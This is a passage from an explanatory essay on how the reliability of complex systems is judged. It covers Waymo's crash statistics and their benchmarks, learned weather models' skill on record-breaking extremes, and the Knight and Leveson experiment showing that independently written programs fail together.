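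Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, which is 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes no difference. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in roughly half a million miles.

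Other operators don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes, but outsiders can't tell whether that is high or low for the distance driven.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, works around the missing mileage by comparing each crash type's share of all crashes between driverless cars and human drivers. This method can't show whether driverless cars crash less, but it can include every operator. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. The share of crashes involving a turn across an oncoming vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Both results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo reports.

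These analyses are not fully independent, because all of them rely on crash reports that the operators wrote. Teoh and colleagues also took Waymo's mileage from the company. If Waymo missed crashes or overstated its miles, both rate comparisons would be wrong in the same direction. The wording of the reports can also introduce error. Jang used a language model to determine from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang concluded that the operators' wording had biased the model, and used the damage records for the main result.

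Insurance claims allow a comparison with human drivers that doesn't depend on police reports. According to Waymo, studies by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

### Comparable roads and empty cars

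The published figures make it possible to compare the two human benchmarks. These are injury crashes per million miles, with Waymo's underreporting correction removed by multiplying by 0.68:

| City | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues | Human rate, Waymo, correction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 |

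The two estimates of the crash rate for human drivers agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times higher. This is probably because Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs. Waymo's method seems fairer here, but it means that the headline reduction of 90% in San Francisco depends heavily on this weighting. With the lower human rate and the same correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 64%.

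Adjusting for location does not account for every difference in driving conditions. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. They couldn't adjust for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Waymo says it can't adjust for time of day for a similar reason, although crash rates are higher late at night.

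A driverless car can also travel empty, with no occupants to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. Since airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, empty cars probably explain only a small part of the overall reduction.

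The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo improves on current traffic, but beating it doesn't establish that the cars drive as well as an attentive person. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe".

### Outcomes that are still too rare

Teoh and colleagues studied 50 million driverless miles and found no deaths. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so even a fleet with the same fatal crash rate would have had a one in three chance of recording no deaths over that distance.

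At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven so far. If Waymo's cars had been in at most one, that would be statistically significant evidence that they are less deadly, but two would be slightly too many. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test fatal crashes separately, so it includes them in the category of serious injury or worse.

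The same problem affects individual cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none. The figures for less severe crashes in Atlanta are much more reliable.

In the older data, Teoh and colleagues found three police-reportable crashes between Waymo's cars and cyclists. That rate was slightly above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times higher. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 cyclist injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 65.

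### New software and new places

All of these calculations assume that past miles resemble future ones and that the miles are independent. Independence is doubtful when every car runs the same software. A fault that appears in heavy rain could affect hundreds of cars on one afternoon, and a year of driving in dry weather would not reveal it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another.

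Software updates raise a more awkward problem because, on a strict view, each release is a new system whose count of miles starts again at zero. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. It points out that researchers also pool data from different manufacturers when they study features such as automatic braking.

Pooling the miles from all releases shows whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but it is much less informative about the release on the road today. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and had driven the last 10 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes over the full 271.3 million would still be about 82%, because older versions drove most of those miles.

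One alternative is to assume that repairs steadily improve software and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target for flight software. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. An extrapolation can also go wrong much sooner, because an update may introduce a new fault while fixing an old one.

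A developer could keep some of the old evidence rather than all or none of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving earlier miles less weight when a car moves to a new area. At a weight of one half, 200 million old miles would count as 100 million. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, suggests recording which parts of a system each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. For example, a new map display might leave the crash record valid, while a new planning network would invalidate most of it. Srivastava has not yet tested the idea. Both approaches also require engineering judgement, because the crash record alone can't determine the weight or the dependencies.

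Waymo has some evidence that its record holds when its service changes. In a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the company said that its results held up as it added airport service and expanded into Atlanta. However, none of its five areas gets much snow, so the record so far provides very little evidence about driving in snow.

### Simulated miles

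Simulation helps with updates because a developer can run every new release through the same situations before it reaches the road. It also helps with rare dangers. A crash rate depends on how often each situation occurs and how likely a crash is when it does. Road data can supply the first figure, and a simulator can estimate the second by running a rare, dangerous situation thousands of times.

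Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure on the road, but it only covers crashes that human drivers got into. A driverless car might have fatal crashes of a kind that people rarely have.

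Simulated traffic can also be unrealistic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated test runs of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated car crashed once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The software may really be that bad, or the simulated drivers around it may behave in ways that real ones don't, such as failing to brake for a car that hesitates. To find out, a developer would need to compare the crash rate with the same software's record on real roads.

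Comparing simulated driving with real driving works well for common events. If hard braking and minor bumps occur as often in the simulator as on the street, the simulated traffic is probably realistic in those respects. For fatal crashes, the comparison would take hundreds of millions of road miles, which the simulation was meant to avoid. The aircraft simulations had a similar weakness, since their results depended on which encounters the designers included.

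### Starting from a prior

The zero-failure bound does not account for what engineers knew about a car before road testing. After the same number of failure-free miles, the bound is the same for a car with two independent braking systems and years of successful tests as for a newly built one. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) propose using such knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference.

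An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could honestly provide one. The conservative version needs only a simpler statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least ten times safer than a human driver". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

Let θ be that prior confidence, ε the rate the engineers were aiming for, and p the higher rate that they need to rule out. After n miles without a death, the worst case is that a good car is only just good enough, at ε, and a bad one is only just too dangerous, slightly above p. The odds that the car meets the requirement are then at least:

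θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

With p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a tenth of that, reaching 95% confidence takes the following distances:

| Prior confidence that the car is at least ten times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Driving 76 million miles without a death multiplies the odds by only 2.1, whatever the starting confidence. Someone who began at 50% would now be at 68%. The third row requires far fewer than 275 million miles because it starts with most of the confidence already in place, and the last row starts with all of it.

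The conservative method also requires far more driving when deaths occur during testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examined a case with 43 deaths. Under its assumed prior, the method needed ten to twenty times as many miles as the alternatives, which already needed an impractical number.

A strong prior is reasonable if it rests on evidence that other people can examine, such as proofs about the braking logic or a simulator that has predicted road results well. But it is hard to turn that evidence into a number like 90%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) argues that there is no accepted method yet and recommends a flat prior in the meantime. A flat prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, and with it the required distance is again 275 million miles.

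## Weather forecasting: agreement with measurements and with physics

Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, whereas a car company may need years of driving to learn how often its cars kill someone. Forecasters can compare each global forecast with thousands of measurements, and can test a new model on decades of past weather before anyone relies on it. These conditions are close to ideal for a cross-check, and weather centres have put learned models into daily service based on their scores, without a proof.

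It isn't clear what formal verification of a learned weather model would prove, because whether a forecast is right depends on the atmosphere as well as the network. The physics-based models that learned models compete with have no proof of accuracy either. Engineers can guarantee a few modest properties. For example, *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes limits inside one learned system that stop quantities such as rainfall from going negative.

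### How forecasters keep score

A forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its analysis by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast from its physics model, the IFS (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The IFS then works forward in time by solving equations for the motion of air. Most learned models also start from an analysis, but they calculate the next state with a neural network trained on past weather.

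For a single forecast, the usual score is the root mean square error. Forecasters square the error at every place and time, average the squares, and take the square root. Weather centres also run ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts meant to cover the range of likely outcomes. If 15 of 50 members break a heat record, the forecast probability is 0.3. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, so it is 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't. Another score, the CRPS, uses the temperatures themselves:

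CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between two members

If the temperature turns out to be 23 °C, an ensemble of 20, 22 and 24 °C scores 1.67 − 1.33, or about 0.33. An ensemble with all three members at 22 °C scores 1. Lower is better for all these scores. On average, a forecaster gets the best Brier score and CRPS by reporting the true probabilities.

### From ERA5 to daily service

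Most developers train learned weather models on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, because the models need many examples of how weather develops and raw measurements have too many gaps. ECMWF made ERA5 by blending decades of observations with forecasts from one fixed version of its physics model, a procedure called reanalysis. ERA5 has values for every cell of a global grid, including cells with no instrument nearby. The cells are about 28 kilometres wide at the equator. A typical model learns to predict the weather six hours ahead and repeats that step to make longer forecasts.

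This works very well on average. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from the IFS, over land in 2020. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Fuxi, from a team in Shanghai, had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). Huawei's Pangu-Weather did not, but all three models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly every lead time.

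Learned ensembles have also overtaken the physics ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% better than the IFS ensemble's, and WeatherGen, the operational version of Google's GenCast, was 17% better. A simple statistical correction improved the IFS ensemble by 14%. Much of the learned models' advantage on ordinary days therefore probably comes from removing the known local biases of physics models.

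*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF's own learned model, AIFS, became operational in February 2025, after running four times a day in a public trial since October 2023. An ensemble version with 51 members followed in July. ECMWF upgraded both on 12 May 2026 and stopped running models from outside developers at the same time (ECMWF, 2026). The American weather agency NOAA introduced three systems in December 2025: a single learned forecast called AIGFS, a learned ensemble called AIGEFS, and HGEFS, which combines the learned ensemble with a physics-based one. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google's model has predicted hurricane tracks more accurately this year than the official forecasts.

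ECMWF and NOAA still run their physics models alongside the learned ones. They would find it hard to stop, because learned forecasts start from an analysis that comes partly from a physics model.

### The same data in training and testing

Researchers usually train a model on some years of ERA5 and test it on later ones, but this doesn't reveal errors that are in ERA5 every year. Suppose ERA5 is always one degree too warm in a certain valley. A model trained on it will learn to be one degree too warm there, and a test against ERA5 won't reveal the error. A second learned model will probably have the same error, because it learned from the same data.

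A thermometer in the valley would reveal the problem, because station measurements contain no physics model and an error that comes from the blending can't cancel out. Satellites can help in the same way at sea. Clare and colleagues compared AIFS v2 and the physics model with satellite measurements of wave height, and found that AIFS v2's errors were about 10% smaller.

Weather station readings aren't fully independent of ERA5, which already uses many of them, so a thermometer that always reads too high can bias both the training and the test. Stations are also sparse. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 of them for a land grid of about 352,000 cells, which leaves more than 98% of the cells without one.

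Another approach is to train without the reanalysis. ECMWF now runs a prototype, AI-DOP, that learns only from observations and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them. Agreement between AI-DOP and a model trained on ERA5 would be stronger evidence than agreement between two models trained on ERA5, although faulty instruments could still affect both AI-DOP and the ERA5-trained model.

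### Weather beyond the training data

Zhang and colleagues tested how the models perform in weather more extreme than any in their training data. For each land cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the years on which most of the models were trained. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record, so a mild January day could be a heat record if it was warmer than every January reading for that cell in those years.

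At two times of day throughout 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these records belong to the same event, since a single heatwave, like the one in Siberia early that year, can break records in many neighbouring cells.

The ranking reversed for record-breaking events, with HRES making smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The learned models also predicted too few records. Their forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it underpredicted heat and wind records only slightly.

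The ranking was the same in 2018. It also held when Zhang and colleagues defined records over a moving 31-day window instead of a calendar month, and when they tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They concluded that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit.

### What the missed records mean

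A perfect model could show part of this pattern. Suppose the best possible forecast for tomorrow is a bell curve centred on 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 38 °C. On days when the temperature breaks the record, it averages about 41.1 °C, so the prediction is on average 3.1 degrees too low. When the temperature beats the record by at least 2 degrees, the average error is 4.7 degrees. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the model has no cap on its predictions.

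Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, and Wessel and colleagues both raise this objection. It explains why the errors grow, but not fully why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would also average 38 °C on those days and look just as cool.

The choice of reference explains some of the difference. Following the usual practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis from which HRES itself starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, scoring every model against each reference in turn. Two days ahead, whether learned models or physics did better on temperature records depended on the reference. Wessel and colleagues found a similar pattern with ensembles:

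| Forecasts of extreme temperatures | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi compared with HRES, 2020 | Learned models better | HRES better |
| GenCast trained on ERA5 compared with the IFS ensemble, 2020 | GenCast better | IFS better |
| WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, tuned to the operational analysis, compared with the IFS ensemble, 2022 | Mixed | Learned models better |

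This is the shared error from the valley example on a global scale. The learned models score best against the reference they were trained on, and a researcher who used only that reference could easily mistake this for greater skill. The two references also differ in which heat records they contain. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 record-breaking heat readings and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

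For wind, however, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so that part of the original finding is better supported.

### The newer ensembles

Each learned model in the April study issues a single forecast. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes an outside researcher who called these models an "older generation". Zhang and colleagues did not test learned ensembles such as GenCast, but expected them to have similar trouble because they train on the same historical data.

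Wessel and colleagues found that two newer learned models forecast record heat three days ahead better than the IFS ensemble, with Brier scores 24% better for WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for WeatherGen. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The statistically corrected IFS did about as well as the learned models on this second measure, but had a worse Brier score.

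These figures use the operational analysis, which favours models tuned to it. Against weather station measurements, WeatherNext 2's advantage for records was 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half, but all the ensembles scored worse. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, and more than 60% were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble. Part of the reason is that a thermometer measures one spot while a forecast describes a whole grid cell, but people planning for a heatwave also need to know how hot it will get where they live.

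Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind, using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. In two-day forecasts scored against ERA5, all four beat the IFS ensemble on temperature, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Three were also 16% to 19% better on wind, while a small version of GenCast was 29% worse.

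A better score doesn't always mean better warnings. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from cases where no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that never happened. When a record did fall, its forecast was about 3% worse than the physics ensemble's on the ordinary CRPS. Fewer false alarms are useful, but a city preparing for a heatwave also needs to know how hot it will get. When cold went far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's error was roughly half the physics ensemble's.

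Forecasts of the most extreme heat remain largely untested. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far each event exceeded the previous record, in units of the normal year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. Only 28 heat readings in 2022 exceeded the record by more than two units, and some of those probably came from the same heatwave. As with fatal car crashes, there are too few cases to support a strong claim.

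### Trusting a model nobody can follow

Nobody can trace a forecast through millions of network weights to see why it should be right. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that such tracing is unnecessary. On his view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time.

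Durán requires more than a good track record. He looks for three kinds of evidence of reliability: technical performance, sound scientific practice, and acceptance by a community able to judge the results. He gives the example of a network that classified people in ID photos as criminals or non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. In his view, that score gave nobody a good reason to believe, based on a person's face, that they were a criminal.

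Learned weather models meet this standard much better. They predict physical quantities that anyone can measure, and the centres that use them publish their errors. It is harder to say which cases the word "reliable" covers. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that comparing a doctor with a medical AI can give different results for the whole population and for patients with one disease. Weather comparisons also depend on the cases included. GraphCast forecast wind better than HRES overall but did worse on record winds. WeatherGen was 21% better than the physics ensemble on record heat worldwide, but only 1% to 2% better in Australia and the southern middle latitudes.

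A network that has forecast well can also become less accurate, without being changed itself, when its input data change. When ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS with the analysis from its upgraded physics model, errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20%. Clare and colleagues addressed this by training the new version on samples of the new analysis. ECMWF is also preparing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, and models that switch to it will need new tests. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the first data.

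Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a different objection, that a model whose outputs match the world need not work the way the world does. In the earlier version of AIFS, for example, the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, did not form properly, and vertical winds were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. The usual tests gave little sign of these problems. The new version corrected them, but the correction did not directly improve its scores.

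Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough for prediction, so someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can ignore the Hadley circulation, but someone using the model to study how the tropics work can't. The mechanism also matters for forecasts in a climate that differs from the training years, because past scores are weaker evidence there and a realistic circulation would be a separate reason for confidence.

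### When several models agree

Forecasters usually have several models and feel more confident when the models agree. The biologist Richard Levins defended this kind of reasoning in a 1966 essay on models of animal and plant populations, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that every model simplifies, but if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

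Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement among models establishes a conclusion if one of the models is known to be true, since anything they all imply must then be true. Usually nobody knows that, and often every model is false, so their agreement might reflect an assumption they share. Orzack and Sober also questioned what it means to call two models independent.

Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026, is a good test of both positions. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the European and American physics ensembles both put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The learned ensembles from Google, ECMWF and NOAA favoured a faster storm farther east, which was closer to what happened. Before landfall, the models within each group broadly agreed, but the two groups contradicted each other.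 A forecaster couldn't tell which group was right from the agreement within it, as Orzack and Sober would expect.

Levins could answer that neither group was very independent. The physics models solve similar equations. The learned models are trained on much of the same historical weather data, and NOAA's single forecast comes from a fine-tuned Google DeepMind model, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. Agreement between related models is weaker evidence, but they can still agree on a correct answer, as the learned models did for Isaias.

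The April study shows the danger more clearly. Three organisations built GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi separately, but all three models underestimated the records. The models had learned from the same reanalysis, and developers usually train models of this type to predict an average. Zhang and colleagues also report that the models' forecasts of records were correlated, and take this as a sign that the models err on the same events. This is weaker evidence, because the forecasts of two perfect models would also be perfectly correlated.

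Agreement between a physics model and a learned one is closer to what Levins had in mind. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that NOAA's combined ensemble beat both its physics and its learned components in early tests. One would expect this if the components' errors partly differ, although having more members may also have helped.

Weather forecasters can count from old forecasts how often two models agreed and were both wrong. If both models predicted frost on the same 1,000 nights and it froze on 900 of them, their joint forecast was right 90% of the time, however much the models have in common. For heat far beyond the record, there are too few past cases to count, so a forecaster has to judge whether the models are likely to share an error.

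## Twenty-seven independently written programs

In 1986 two computer scientists published an experiment in which they could count how often separately written programs were wrong together. They had 27 programs for the same task and a trusted answer for each of a million inputs, a combination that most cross-checks lack. Weather forecasters, for example, sometimes have to guess whether separately built models will be wrong together, because there are too few past cases to count. The 27 programs were written by people, so they were not learned systems.

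### Copies and versions

Engineers install spares in case a part breaks, but a spare copy of a program contains the same programming mistakes as the original. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two navigation units that ran identical software, taken from the earlier Ariane 4. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, and a number that depended on this speed became too large for the space the code allowed for it. The main unit and its backup both shut down. The rocket veered off course 37 seconds after launch and broke up, at a cost of more than $370 million.

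N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in the late 1970s, runs different programs side by side instead of copies of one program. Several teams write these programs, called versions, from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system uses the majority output. The method's "fundamental conjecture," as Avizienis called it, is that working separately makes similar errors in two versions unlikely. If versions fail independently in the statistical sense, two versions that each fail once in 1,000 inputs fail together only once in a million.

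A second, independently written program might not have saved Ariane 5, because its team would have started from the same flawed specification. That specification required the navigation units to stop when they detected an error of this type, and it left out the new rocket's flight path.

If the conjecture held, testing would also take less work. Some researchers proposed running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accepting every output that matched, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers. Others used disagreement to detect errors. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

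### A million radar problems

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the conjecture. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It had to produce 241 results for each input, including intermediate ones.

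To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, so that the tests would not remove the same mistake from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

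The programs were very reliable. Over a million test inputs, six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656. The average was 702 failures.

If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, with a standard deviation of 11. This happened 1,255 times, which is 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs.

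In their published counts, the average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, where independence predicts 0.36. So when one program failed, a second one picked at random also failed about 1.8% of the time. Even if two failing programs always gave the same wrong answer, agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 54 in favor of the answer being correct, compared with about 1,900 under independence. Agreement was good evidence, but much weaker than anyone relying on the conjecture would have calculated.

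### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics. But the programs had to compare numbers with limited precision, so two angles could count as different while their cosines counted as equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

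Another fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Knight and Leveson believed the specification caused none of the shared faults. They attributed these two faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. The students did not copy from their neighbours either, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart.

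Two programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found joint failures that came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. The same kind of input triggered these faults.

### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let t(x) be the chance that one picked at random fails on input x. Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability t(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives:

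P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

Here E[t] is the average of t over all inputs and Var(t) is its variance, which measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a hard input with probability t = 0.1, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, because the first program fails only on hard inputs, where the second fails 10% of the time.

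In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the variance term accounts for about 97% of the joint failures. The excess is not evidence that the students influenced each other, because people working in complete isolation would also produce it if they found the same inputs hard.

Voting still helps, but less than it would if the programs failed independently. Across all possible groups of three of Knight and Leveson's programs, a majority failed on about 37 inputs in a million on average. That failure rate is 19 times lower than the average single program's, but with independent failures it would have been more than 600 times lower. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a vote needs to fail less than once in a billion inputs, starting from programs that fail twice in 10,000. It needs 17 under a pattern of input difficulty they considered reasonable, compared with five if failures are independent.

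If most programs fail on an input, voting makes an error more likely. With t = 0.6, a majority vote of three programs is wrong 65% of the time, and a larger panel is wrong even more often.

These formulas describe the average over all possible programs, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Nobody can calculate t(x) for a new task without writing many programs, so the only way to learn how often two programs fail together is to test them together. That takes as long as testing one program to the same standard, which is far too long for flight software. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that, for this reason,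 no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs.

### Making different inputs hard

An engineer can also try to change which inputs each team finds hard. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extend the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance becomes a covariance:

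P(both fail) = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose again that each method makes 1% of inputs hard, with t = 0.1. The result depends on how much the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1%, the overlap expected by chance | 1 in a million |
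| None | Never |

The third row is what independence predicts, and two methods whose weaknesses differ enough can do better than that. Such methods are hard to find. Airbus required different teams to use different methods for the A320's flight control software, although certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against separate versions for its 777, arguing that keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that this communication is itself a defence against mistakes in the requirements.

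The mistakes shared by the 1986 programs suggest that superficial differences between programs would do little to prevent shared mistakes. A programmer who forgets that a straight line can have an angle of 180 degrees will forget it in any programming language. A second method that never calculated the angle would avoid the problem.

### The reply from the N-version side

Avizienis and several of his former students at UCLA objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practised it. They called the programming process "casual", said that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and argued that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

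Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they acknowledged that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The students had also tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests. UCLA's 64-page specification told the programmers which algorithms to use, which would have left less room for their programs to differ.

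Their strongest point is that the UCLA group had counted identical faults rather than joint failures and had not tested for independence. The count of faults is also less reassuring than it looks, because testing after acceptance found five more faults in the UCLA programs, two of which were identical. Five faults are too few to prove anything, but the result is what one would expect if ordinary testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings.

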